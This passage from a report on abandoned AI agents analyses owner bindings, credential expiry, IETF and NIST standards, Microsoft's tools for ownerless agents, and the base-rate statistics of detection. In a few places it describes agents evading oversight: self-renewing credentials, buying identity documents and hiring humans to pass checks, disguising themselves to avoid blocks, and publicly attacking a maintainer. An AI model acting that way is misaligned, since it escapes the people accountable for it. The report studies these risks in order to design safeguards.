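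A shorter validity period exposes abandoned agents sooner but gives living principals more chances to forget to renew. Suppose every owned session starts with a binding, principals renew late one time in 100, and each late renewal leaves an agent unbound for three days. With 90-day validity, about 333 owned sessions a day would be unbound for this reason alone (999,900 × 0.01 × 3/90).

| Validity | Average wait | Longest wait | Abandoned sessions still bound, out of 60 | Owned sessions unbound through late renewal |
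|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2 | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 7 | 333 |
| 365 days | about 183 days | 365 days | 30 | 82 |

All the rates behind the last two columns are invented, but with any realistic rates, a lapsed binding would often have an innocent explanation. Unlike with a binding that never existed, the issuer can check, because it knows who last answered for the agent and can phone them, an option Shambaugh didn't have.

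None of this works if software can renew the credential by itself. Chan and colleagues model the issuing of agent IDs on Let's Encrypt, which lets web servers renew their certificates automatically. A successful renewal shows that the server is running and controls its web address, but not that anybody looks after it. An abandoned agent could renew its owner binding the same way for as long as it ran. Even a renewal email might not be enough, because many people give agents access to their inboxes, and an agent could click the link. Renewal has to involve something the agent can't reach, such as a fingerprint check on the principal's phone or a conversation with the issuer.

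Nobody would confirm an agent several times a day. An issuer could instead ask a person to confirm it every 90 days and let software obtain a new one-day credential each day in between. A cancellation would then take full effect within a day, even at counterparties that never check the cancellation list.

Companies raise a further problem because they continue to exist after the employees responsible for their agents leave. If a company's IT department renews every credential in bulk, the company stays on record as the principal of agents that nobody there remembers. A named person who knows what the agent does needs to renew its credential. A company directory that records an owner for each agent, such as Microsoft's, could prompt this check when the owner leaves, without waiting for the credential to lapse.

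### When the principal dies or logs off

Some agents run on systems where nothing expires. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain so that no single operator can alter it or stop the programs on it. Such an agent can fund itself by trading from its own wallet. If its principal dies, it keeps running, because the key that proves ownership stays valid and nothing on the blockchain records the death. If it runs out of money, it freezes, but anyone can revive it by adding money to the wallet, even decades later.

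Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. Once a registry accepts proof that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The fiction builds on a real Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, which lets people leave digital tokens to others in a will.

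Hu and Fangting then look for ways to abuse their own design. Somebody could bribe the people who certify deaths, have a living owner declared dead and take over the agent. Whoever held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the agent's income. Worst of all, an agent that passes automatically to another person would give that person a financial reason to kill its owner. They add safeguards, such as several independent certifiers and a waiting period in which a supposedly dead owner can object, but each one brings back an institution that blockchains were designed to avoid. In the final round, the agent buys identity documents, hires people to pass the human checks for it, and becomes its own heir through a false binding.

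The two played both sides of this contest with the help of language models, so it shows how such a scheme might fail but not how often. Several of the failures arise because the scheme needs proof that somebody has died. Expiry avoids this problem because it relies on proof that the principal is alive, which the principal can give in person. A dead principal's credential would lapse within 90 days without any announcement. Nobody would gain by faking or causing a death, because a lapse doesn't hand the agent to anyone. An heir who wanted the agent could apply as a new principal and go through the same checks. An owner who spent months in hospital would also lose the binding, but could restore it afterwards.

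Expiry doesn't stop the agent, however. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that on an open blockchain, even their imaginary rule would bind only those who chose to follow it.

More often, the principal is alive but has logged off. An agent may keep working after the session in which a user authorised it ends, for example to watch prices overnight. Whoever deploys the agent needs to decide beforehand whether its credential expires with the session, passes to another person or requires a new authorisation. Expiry would interrupt legitimate overnight work. Passing the credential to a team would keep the work going, but each member might assume that somebody else was watching the agent. Requiring a new authorisation avoids both problems but interrupts someone. The catering firm's manager might let the purchasing agent watch prices at any hour but require a new authorisation before it buys anything.

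Investigators would also need to know which authorisation applied when. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that audit records treat authorisation as a state that changes over time. An investigator could then check whether an agent still had permission when it acted, as well as whether it had ever had it.

### Standards after IETF 127

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) considered proposed identity and permission systems for agents in the November 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and judged it "too early to assess whether they will prove effective or practical at scale". They expected difficulties with cost, with fitting the schemes into existing systems and with people tampering with or avoiding them. The documents standards bodies have produced since then mostly describe designs and plans, so they don't settle the matter. In December 2026, Flanagan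 judged several of the approaches interesting but thought that deciding when to use them, and what information they should convey, may be at least as hard as developing them.

Different IETF groups are working on different parts of the procedure. One of them, WIMSE, is writing a standard for credentials that tie a running piece of software to a key. Minutes from the IETF's July 2026 meeting show that the draft had reached the group's final round of comments. Its authors described the remaining feedback as details and aimed to finish before IETF 127 in San Francisco that November. Such a credential could carry a sub-agent's identity, but identifying a program doesn't establish which person is responsible for it.

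Another group, Web Bot Auth, works on how programs present credentials to websites. Under the IETF's draft protocol, a program signs its web requests and publishes its public keys at a known address, where the website can fetch them. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card that can give the program's identity, purpose, keys and expected number of requests. A seller could use the signature and card to check who operates the catering firm's agent.

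The link between key and operator has been disputed. According to IETF (2025) minutes of a November 2025 meeting in Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. Publishing a key therefore doesn't prove that the publisher controls it. Three other participants wanted the group to define the problem and its uses before going further, and one of them suggested an existing method as a less demanding alternative.

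Even a reliable signature might identify the wrong party when the goal is to detect ownerless agents. *WG Action*, the IETF notice that set up the group, gives its aim as letting a program show that it belongs to a company or developer, or that it is part of a product. If thousands of customers use one company's agent product, the company's signature would be valid for all of them, including a customer who died last year. The seller would know which company to complain to, which may be enough to get an agent stopped, but not whether this agent had a living principal.

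Work on tracing authority from one agent to the next is at an earlier stage. IETF 127 included a "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT, a type of meeting the IETF uses to explore interest in a subject before deciding whether to form a working group. The session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, set aside 45 minutes to discuss a proposed charter, more than for any other item.

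In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how to handle delegated authority, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task. It proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and SCIM. Companies use SCIM to create and remove accounts across many systems at once, so it could help an employer remove an agent everywhere after its owner left, provided the employer knew the agent existed.

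NIST received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, announced a session for 10 November on how they had shaped a planned demonstration project. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still described the project as "potential" that month on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre had published a summary of the responses and was inviting further comments with no closing date.

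The demonstration would take place inside companies, where an employer can control both its agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, but they say later versions could cover agents that deal with the public. A maintainer in Shambaugh's position, facing a stranger's agent, would have to wait for such a version.

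## Finding abandoned agents inside one organisation

Employers can start looking for agents without owners now, without waiting for NIST's demonstration project. Since 2025, Microsoft has given its business customers software that lists their agents, records who owns each one and flags an agent when the person who made it leaves.

An organisation can detect its abandoned agents by their missing owners because it keeps the register, knows its staff and can switch agents off. When an employee resigns, the organisation closes their account in its staff directory. Any agent registered to them then has an owner who no longer works there, and the organisation can act on this straight away.

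The company is still the principal of an agent in this position and would normally have to answer for what it does, so the agent isn't yet ownerless in the sense used so far. But it lacks a named person who knows about it. Microsoft calls such an agent "ownerless" as soon as its maker has gone.

### What happens in Microsoft 365 when an agent's maker leaves

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Employees can build agents in it with several tools. Agent Builder, inside Copilot, makes agents from written instructions. Copilot Studio allows more precise settings and can automate business processes. Agents in SharePoint, the document-sharing service, draw on the documents stored there. Developers also use Agents Toolkit and Foundry. Some of these agents only answer questions, so Microsoft uses "agent" more broadly than this report does.

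The company's IT administrators see these agents in a register in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft describes a card there that counts "Agents without owners". Selecting "Assign Owner" on the card opens the register, filtered to show only those agents. Only an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator can then assign an owner. They have four choices:

| Choice | What happens | Which agents it covers |
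|---|---|---|
| **Block** | Nobody in the organisation can use the agent until an administrator unblocks it | Agents made with any of the tools above, with a weaker effect on some |
| **Delete** | The agent and its files disappear permanently | Agent Builder |
| **Assign a new owner** | The new owner can edit or delete the agent and open files the old owner uploaded; the old owner loses all access | Shared agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio |
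| **Reassign in bulk** | The selected agents all go to their former owners' managers | Agent Builder |

Microsoft first let admins block and delete ownerless Copilot agents. *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) scheduled these controls for late August to mid-September 2025, at that time only for agents from Agent Builder and Agents Toolkit. Microsoft's *Agent ownership reassignment* (2025) scheduled the assignment of new owners for late October to late November, a few weeks later than first planned. Bulk reassignment followed in May 2026.

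If nobody knows what an agent does, blocking it is probably the safest first step, because anyone who still depends on it will complain and an administrator can reverse the block. But Microsoft notes that blocking an agent made with SharePoint or Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, so it may still work elsewhere. Deletion can't be undone, and it could destroy files that explain the agent's purpose. Reassignment keeps a useful agent running, but the company must find a suitable new owner who, according to Microsoft, also has a Copilot licence.

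Administrators still have to start the reassignment of ownerless agents. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025) promised rules that would automatically block risky agents, delete inactive ones and reassign ownerless ones to managers. Microsoft marked this item as launched in May 2026, but on the same day its *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* (2026) said that bulk reassignment ran only on demand and that automation would come in a later update. An agent whose maker left would therefore stay ownerless until an administrator next opened the page and ran the rule.

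Pentyala, who writes a blog about Microsoft's business software, demonstrates the rule in an organisation with eight agents that need new owners. An administrator selects the agents, clicks "Run" and checks that each one now lists the former owner's manager as its owner. The rule can't reassign an agent if the staff directory lists no manager for the person who left.

The card also misses agents whose makers still work at the company but have forgotten them. Suppose five of the 12 forgotten agents at the earlier company with 200 agents belonged to people who have since left. The card would count only those five, because the other seven would appear to have valid owners.

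Microsoft has begun to address this with two further checks, both in preview, so customers can try them before the final release. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes an inactivity policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would catch an agent that has stopped doing anything, but not one that compiles a report every night for a mailbox nobody reads. The log also describes policies that make people reconfirm their agents periodically, much as a principal would renew an owner binding. Those could catch the nightly report if people think about the question before confirming.

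### Agents missing from the register

An administrator can't find an unregistered agent by filtering the register. For example, an employee might install OpenClaw on a work laptop, connect it to their email and tell no one. To find it, the company needs another source of information to compare with the register.

Microsoft uses the organisation's own computers as that source. Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that its security software, Defender, and its device-management software, Intune, would look for agents on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw for customers in an early-access programme. It planned to add other agents, such as Claude Code. Administrators can see which devices run OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft also began a preview in which the register imports agents that a company runs on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. By July, agents found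 on individual devices were also appearing in the register, according to Smith (2026) in *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally*.

These searches find an agent by its traces, as Agent Detector does, and the company can look for its owner only afterwards. The laptop's user is an obvious person to ask. This search would miss an agent on a personal computer or an unsupported system.

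Microsoft has more power over agents that need its services to run than over agents that don't, such as OpenClaw on a laptop. In 2026 it replaced the interface through which some agents registered. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop functioning unless someone registered them again before it closed on 15 June. A missing record would have been enough to stop those agents, without an investigation.

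### Agents that use an employee's login

An agent can also go unnoticed by working through a properly registered person's account. Petri's article for IT administrators, *The Agents Entra Can't See*, describes three ways an unmanaged agent can get into a company's systems. Entra is Microsoft's service for managing staff accounts and logins.

An agent that an employee connects as an application is the easiest to find, because granting it permission leaves a record that an administrator can review. If the employee instead gives the agent their username and password, it can sign in through one of Microsoft's built-in applications, and Entra then records an ordinary sign-in by that employee. An agent is hardest to find when it runs on a computer set aside for it, such as a new Mac Mini that somebody has expensed. If the employee can register that computer as a company device, the agent passes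 every login check as that employee on a trusted machine.

Petri recommends closing off these routes where possible, for example by requiring a second login step and not letting employees register their own devices. To find agents that have already got in, an organisation has to examine the computer itself. Its logs might show a browser running without a visible window, or a program contacting an AI company's servers.

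If an employee leaves, closing their account should also cut off any agent that uses it, although access the agent has already obtained may last a little longer. The company might therefore stop the agent without learning that it existed. An agent on a shared account is more likely to outlast its maker, because the company has no reason to close the account when one user leaves.

Both arrangements appear to be common. *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% relied on shared service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, based the report on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

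### A new owner who doesn't know about the agent

Reassigning an agent fixes its record, but it doesn't ensure that the new owner understands the agent. Microsoft requires every agent with its own identity in Entra to have a sponsor, a person accountable for it. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, when a sponsor leaves, the role passes automatically to their manager. Unless the company has set up notifications, nobody tells the manager that they are now responsible for the agent, which keeps running with the same permissions.

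Elsewhere, Microsoft instead describes the transfer to a manager as a task that administrators choose to include in a workflow for departing staff. If the transfer happens only when someone has set it up, a company that skips this step would still list the departed sponsor. If it happens automatically, the company would list a current employee who doesn't know about the agent, which may be harder to notice because the record looks correct.

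Bulk reassignment carries a similar risk. Each agent leaves the list of ownerless agents as soon as the rule runs, whether or not its new owner has looked at it. A company that judged its progress by the number on the card could bring that number to zero in an afternoon without learning anything about its agents.

Notification emails help, but people ignore them. A company could instead ask each new owner what the agent does and what would go wrong if it stopped. An owner who can't answer could block the agent and see who complains. Under Entra's rules, a sponsor can disable an agent alone, and the decision can be reversed, though only by an owner or administrator.

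### How many company agents lack an owner

The closest thing to a measured share of agents without owners comes from another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security vendor Zenity paid for and helped to write. It drew 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 15% said 76–100% of their agents had defined ownership. Another 34% said 26–50% did, so at least a third of respondents thought that half or more of their agents had no clear owner.

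These estimates come from people who may not know about all their agents, and each organisation counts equally, whether it has five agents or 5,000. The person who made an agent without "defined ownership" may also still use it every day, so the share of agents that people have actually abandoned could be far lower.

Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey done for Token Security, which sells security software for agents. Of 418 respondents in January 2026, 82% had discovered at least one agent in the past year that their company didn't know it had, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident in their ability to see their agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* points out that a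 company is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally took on.

Zenity and Token Security both benefit if companies worry about unknown agents, and neither counted agents that had lost their owners in its survey. Companies with a register could do so by taking a random sample of their agents, including those found on devices, and asking each recorded owner to explain what their agent does. Microsoft (2026) still listed "who owns each agent" among its customers' open questions in November.

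### Which of these conditions hold on the open internet

An employer can find abandoned agents because it has a list of agents, or can build one by searching its own computers, and it learns when an owner leaves. It can stop an agent whose owner it can't find. If the agent is useful, it can ask another employee to take it over, and that employee can't easily refuse.

Outside the company, no single organisation has such a list. Someone with a home computer can start an agent without telling anyone, and a website that receives its request has no right to inspect the computer. A public register could list only the agents that people chose to enter, so it would miss the rest, as a company register would without the device searches.

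No one reliably learns when a person stops looking after their agent. A bank may hear that a customer has died, but not that a living customer has lost interest. An owner binding that expires would partly make up for this.

On the open internet, the power to stop an agent is split among several parties. Shambaugh could reject the matplotlib agent's code, and GitHub could have closed its account, but neither could have switched off the machine it ran on. A cloud provider can shut down a server it rents out, and a company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer. Each controls only one thing the agent needs, and the agent may be able to buy it elsewhere.

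A stranger's abandoned agent can hardly ever be reassigned, because it has no manager to inherit it and a website that noticed it would have little reason to take it on. In practice, most counterparties could only refuse the agent or let it carry on.

Good company registers would still help outside the company, because employers can use them to find agents that checkpoints miss. If employers found and stopped the agents behind half of the 60 abandoned sessions with valid bindings in the invented population, 70 ownerless sessions a day would remain. A search for missing bindings could still find at most 40 of them, because it could never have found the 30 that employers removed.

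## Working out what a missing binding tells you on the open internet

A company that finds an unfamiliar agent can search its register and ask its staff, but a website usually knows only what the agent shows it, and most agents show very little. Arkose Labs, which sells software for telling people, bots and agents apart, classified the agent sessions it saw in the third quarter of 2026. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, a contributed VentureBeat article, that 97.7% of the sessions Arkose judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented.

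A site that flagged every agent without a disclosure would therefore flag nearly all the harmless ones. How strongly a flag indicates that an agent has no owner depends on u, the share of owned agents that lack a binding.

### How many owned agents lack a binding

Arkose's 97.7% is only a rough guide to u. According to Arkose Labs, its software classifies intent by behaviour, not identity, so a "legitimate" session is one that looked harmless, whether or not the agent had an owner. An abandoned agent that placed the same grocery order every week would probably count as legitimate. Arkose sells to businesses worried about fake sign-ups and stolen accounts, so its data comes mostly from the parts of the web that attract fraud. It also profits if those businesses stop relying on agents to identify themselves.

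The figure could be slightly too high, because Arkose Labs may have counted signed ChatGPT sessions as undisclosed. Its *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* lists ChatGPT's agent mode among the agents that don't disclose themselves. But Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that ChatGPT Agent identified itself with two extra lines in its web requests, one carrying a signature and one saying whose signature it was. The list may just be careless, though, since a marketing page need not match the rules in Arkose's software.

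The 97.7% figure probably understates the share of legitimate agent sessions without a signature that identifies the owner. Arkose Labs also gives the finding as fewer than 3% of legitimate agent sessions carrying a verified signature, and these signatures usually identify the company behind the software rather than the owner. SANS, a security training organisation, examined one signed request and found that the signature covered only the website's name and the address where the public key could be found, and nothing about the customer.

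Independent researchers have counted products instead of sessions. Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to test websites in early 2026 and describe only ChatGPT Agent as announcing itself with a signature. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, studied seven and named four that don't take part in the signing scheme: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. OpenAI makes both Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, but Atlas runs on the user's own computer and ChatGPT Agent runs on remote servers. That may partly explain why Atlas doesn't sign, because a company can protect a signing key more easily on its servers than on a customer's laptop. Neither study measures what share of real traffic carries a signature, and one popular agent that signs could lower u more than a dozen obscure ones.

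Signing has spread since those tests. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI as signing its agents' requests, Amazon's agent platform as signing by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures, but calls the practice "still niche on the open web". CHEQ, another vendor, says Shopify began signing in May 2026 and Google in June. Google signs requests from its bots and crawlers, which fetch pages for Google and not for a particular customer, so its signatures do little to lower the share of unbound personal agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF working group's draft of the protocol, came out on 1 September, after several companies had started signing.

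A credential naming a responsible person is further off. The identity company Socure plans one for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). It would tie an agent to a person or business that Socure has verified, and any site could check it without contacting Socure. Many companies would struggle to supply the details. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that 17% of 900 technology leaders surveyed in the US and UK said they give each agent its own identity. Fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, and these figures are shares of organisations, not of agents.

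Nobody can measure u for the whole web, because no company sees all of it. Companies disagree on when bots overtook people in web traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare dates the change to June 2026, when bots made 57.5% of webpage requests, while the French technology group Thales dates it to 2023. Ownership is harder to see than automation, so estimates of u would probably differ even more.

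### The probability that an unbound agent is ownerless

Suppose websites receive N agent sessions a day, and let b be the base rate, the share of them that are ownerless. Then bN sessions are ownerless and (1 − b)N have an owner. Assume for now that every ownerless agent is unbound. A share u of the owned sessions is unbound too, which adds (1 − b)uN. If a site flags every unbound session, the share of its flags that are right is the ownerless sessions divided by all the flagged ones. N cancels, leaving

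P(ownerless | unbound) = b / (b + (1 − b)u).

In the invented population, N is 1,000,000 and 100 sessions are ownerless, so b is 0.0001.

| Share of owned sessions without a binding (u) | Owned sessions flagged | Ownerless sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 976,902 | 100 | 1 in 9,770 |
| 10% | 99,990 | 100 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
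| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

At Arkose's figure, the flag is almost worthless, because finding no binding raises the probability that an agent session is ownerless only from one in 10,000 to one in 9,770. In general, a missing binding multiplies the odds that an agent is ownerless by 1/u, which is 1.02 when u is 97.7% and 100 when u is 1%.

Half the flags are right when b = (1 − b)u, or u = b/(1 − b), which is almost exactly b when b is small. Adoption therefore has to be closer to complete when ownerless agents are rarer. If one agent in 10,000 is ownerless, only about one owned agent in 10,000 can lack a binding for half the flags to be right. For nine flags in ten to be right, no more than about 11 of the 999,900 owned sessions could be unbound each day.

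Whether one right flag in 101 is good enough depends on what the site does with each flag. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 10,099 daily flags at u = 1%, the work would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight hours each. Nearly all of that time would go to agents that turn out to have owners. If a flag only triggered an automatic request for more information, the same error rate might be tolerable. A site could also combine the missing binding with evidence about the agent's behaviour, so that investigators received fewer agents that have owners.

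The assumption that every ownerless agent is unbound also favours the scheme. If only a share s of them lack a binding, a missing binding multiplies the odds by s/u instead of 1/u. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 ownerless sessions came from abandoned agents with valid bindings, so s was 0.4. At u = 1%, one flag in 251 would then be right. At u = 97.7%, one in about 24,400 would be right, which is worse than picking an agent session at random, so a missing binding would be slight evidence that an agent has an owner. That could happen if large companies registered their agents early and then abandoned some, while hardly anyone registered a personal agent.

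Expiry brings s back up, but at a cost to u. At the invented rates used earlier for abandonment and late renewal, the flags would come out as follows:

| Validity | Ownerless sessions flagged | Owned sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90 days | 93 | 333 | 22% |
| 365 days | 70 | 82 | 46% |

Even with universal registration, fewer than half the flags are correct for any of the three periods. The issuer could raise that share by waiting a few days before it marks an agent as unbound.

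### Owners who don't want a binding

The detection argument assumes that nearly all legitimate agents carry a binding, but u can be high even if they do, because u covers every agent with an owner, including fraudsters' agents. Stojan reports that Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. Suppose that every legitimate agent had a binding and that the other 22.6% of sessions all came from agents whose owners refused to register. About 226,000 owned sessions would still be unbound each day, and one flag in 2,261 would be right. The share of bad actors is probably lower on the web as a whole than in traffic to Arkose's customers, but it would have to be far lower to change the result much.

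Mistaking a fraudster's unbound agent for an ownerless one may not matter to a bank that wants to keep out every agent nobody will answer for, because it wants to refuse both. The error matters to someone who wants to count ownerless agents or find the machine one is running on, because most of the unbound agents they found would have an owner who was hiding.

Honest owners also have reasons to avoid identification. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent their seven agents to the protected site. Only Manus was fully blocked, and the researchers think this was probably because it identifies itself, since Cloudflare lists it in its directory of verified bots. The other six finished their tasks. An agent's developer could reasonably conclude that identifying the agent makes it less useful. Kevin Gosschalk, the head of Arkose, says in Help Net Security's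 *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) that agents are already changing how they identify themselves to avoid being blocked.

Websites could reverse the incentive by giving identified agents benefits that others don't get. According to CHEQ, Shopify allows more calls and certain actions for requests that it has authenticated. But an agent developer gains from this only at sites that recognise the binding, and a site gains from checking only if many agents have one. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, whereas tools for overseeing or undoing an agent's actions help even a company that adopts them alone. A large intermediary such as Cloudflare might overcome this problem by checking for many sites. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026.

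### Knowing that the visitor is an agent

So far the calculation has covered agent sessions only, as if every site could pick them out from its human visitors. Each person whom a site mistakes for an agent adds another false flag. If H is the number of human sessions and f the share of them that the site mistakes for agents, the probability becomes

P(ownerless | flagged) = bN / (bN + (1 − b)uN + fH).

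Suppose the same websites also receive 1,000,000 human sessions a day, and u has fallen to 0.01%. Half the flags would be right if the sites never mistook people for agents. If f, the share of people mistaken for agents, is 1%, the sites flag 10,000 people and only one flag in 102 is right. Even if f is 0.01%, only a third of the flags are right. If the sites can't tell people from agents at all, about one unbound visitor in 10,000 is an ownerless agent. High adoption by agents is therefore not enough unless the sites can also recognise people extremely accurately.

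Current tests can't show that any detector mistakes people for agents rarely enough to be relied on across the open internet. Wang and colleagues trained a program on how 56 undergraduates and seven agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, along with details of their browsers. It made no errors on the sessions held back for testing, but only about 109 of those were human. With that few sessions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.7% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 27,000 people in every million mistaken for agents. The uncertainty is greater still because the sessions came from only 56 people, all students at one university. Socure's claim of 99.99% accuracy comes from controlled laboratory tests and describes how well its software identified particular consumer agents, not how often it mistook people for agents.

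The mistakes would fall more often on people who move through a site sparsely and directly, as agents do. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, found that the people its own model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Someone who knows exactly where to find a form would be more likely to face a demand for credentials than someone who has to look around for it.

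A single visit can also involve both a person and an agent. A customer might log in and compare mattresses, then tell an agent to complete the purchase. Help Net Security reports that Socure's detector returns a confidence score instead of a yes or no for this reason. A site that asks for a binding only at login would miss this agent, because the person logged in.

### The burden of checking everyone

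A site that can't recognise agents could ask every visitor to prove either that they are human or that they have an agent binding. If the check takes a person ten seconds, one million human sessions a day would take up about 2,800 hours of people's time, or 28 hours for each of the 100 ownerless sessions, even if the check caught them all. Fayolle and colleagues warn that requiring visitors to pass several CAPTCHAs may make a site significantly harder to use.

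Some checks avoid the delay by running in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, analyses a visitor's cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour. But visitors give up privacy to save that time, and the check works least well for people who reveal least about themselves, such as those who block cookies and hide the details of their device, because the software has little evidence that they are human.

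A credential could prove that its holder is a real person without giving a name, much as Chan and colleagues suggest for agent bindings. The holder would still have to get it from an issuer, which may ask for documents that some people lack or are afraid to show. Someone reading about an illness or reporting an employer's misconduct might leave the site instead. A site that treated every visitor without a credential as suspect would group these people with ownerless agents, and the people would far outnumber the agents.

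Limiting the check to risky actions, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, would reduce the burden. Arkose plans to let businesses require a person to confirm sensitive steps, such as moving money. Most visitors would then never see a check, but neither would an ownerless agent that only reads pages or posts comments. The agent that attacked Shambaugh, for example, published its post without moving any money.

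A site could also give agents a separate interface, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. Every visitor there is an agent, so the site can require a binding without affecting anyone else, and f is zero. Agents can still use the ordinary pages, though, so the channel would mainly help a site serve agents that have a binding and want to use it.

### Ships that switch off their transponders

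Shipping has used a similar scheme for years. International rules require most large ships to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, so that other ships can avoid them. Coastguards and researchers also use the broadcasts to see who is fishing where. A captain who wants to fish in a closed area can switch the transponder off, and the ship disappears from the public map. The map alone can't show that a ship is missing, because an empty patch of sea looks the same whether or not a ship with its transponder off is there.

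Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used satellite radar to find the silent ships, because radar detects vessels whether or not they are broadcasting. They compared the vessels in radar images from 2017 to 2021 with broadcast positions and found that public tracking missed 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessels.

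Radar independently detected the vessels, but a website has no equivalent way to detect an agent. A missing broadcast is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because rules differ between countries and many vessels have no duty to broadcast publicly. If most of the untracked fishing vessels were working legally, u would be about three-quarters, and a missing broadcast would multiply the odds of illegal fishing by no more than about 1.35. A patrol would do better to look for vessels that aren't broadcasting where fishing is banned, because their location is itself evidence.

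In some ways, the comparison makes agent detection look easier than it is. A steel hull stands out against water, but an agent's request arrives among millions of similar ones from people. A ship can't copy itself or change its shape between two satellite passes, and it eventually has to enter a port, where officials can inspect it. An agent can change its network address and software in minutes, though it has to run on a computer whose owner may notice it.

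### Phone calls with signed caller identity

Telephone companies have tried to make a missing signature informative. Scammers often display a false number to the people they call, so the United States required large phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by mid-2021. The company where a call begins signs it and states how much it knows about the caller. An A-level signature means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number. At B level it knows the customer but not whether they have the right to use the number, and at C level it knows only where the call entered its network.

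Unlike a website, a phone company doesn't need to work out whether a caller should have a signature, because the rules apply to calls from people and machines alike. A missing signature still proves little, because older telephone equipment can't carry signatures, so an honest call can lose its signature on the way. Many robocalls also arrive with a valid signature. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, has published regular counts showing both.

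In the formula, the weight of a missing signature depends on s/u, the share of unwanted calls without a signature divided by the share of wanted calls without one. If the two shares are equal, say 60% each, a missing signature is no evidence of whether a call is unwanted, regardless of how many calls are signed overall. More signing helps only if honest callers get signatures faster than scammers do.

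A scam call can get an A-level signature, the best available. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. The calls displayed a number that belonged to somebody else, yet Lingo Telecom, the company that put them on the network, had given them A-level signatures. Lingo had relied on its customer's word about the number. It later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator.

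The signature didn't stop the calls, but it identified a company that the regulator could penalise. Enforcement is easier on phone networks than on the web because every call has to pass through a phone company, and the regulator can order the others to refuse a company's traffic. Anyone with an internet connection can send a request to a website, and no regulator can cut off every network that might carry it. However, a missing binding on the web might more often reflect a choice by whoever set up the agent, because the binding would travel inside the request itself, whereas a phone call can lose its signature to old equipment that neither the caller nor the recipient controls.

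## Checking for false, stolen and borrowed bindings

The fourth premise of the detection argument is that an ownerless agent can't present a valid binding. An agent can get around this with a false binding, meaning one that is forged, stolen or borrowed, or that names someone who doesn't control the agent. An issuer of owner bindings could make the same mistake as Lingo Telecom, which gave its highest-level signature to calls from a fake President Biden because it believed what its customer said about the number.

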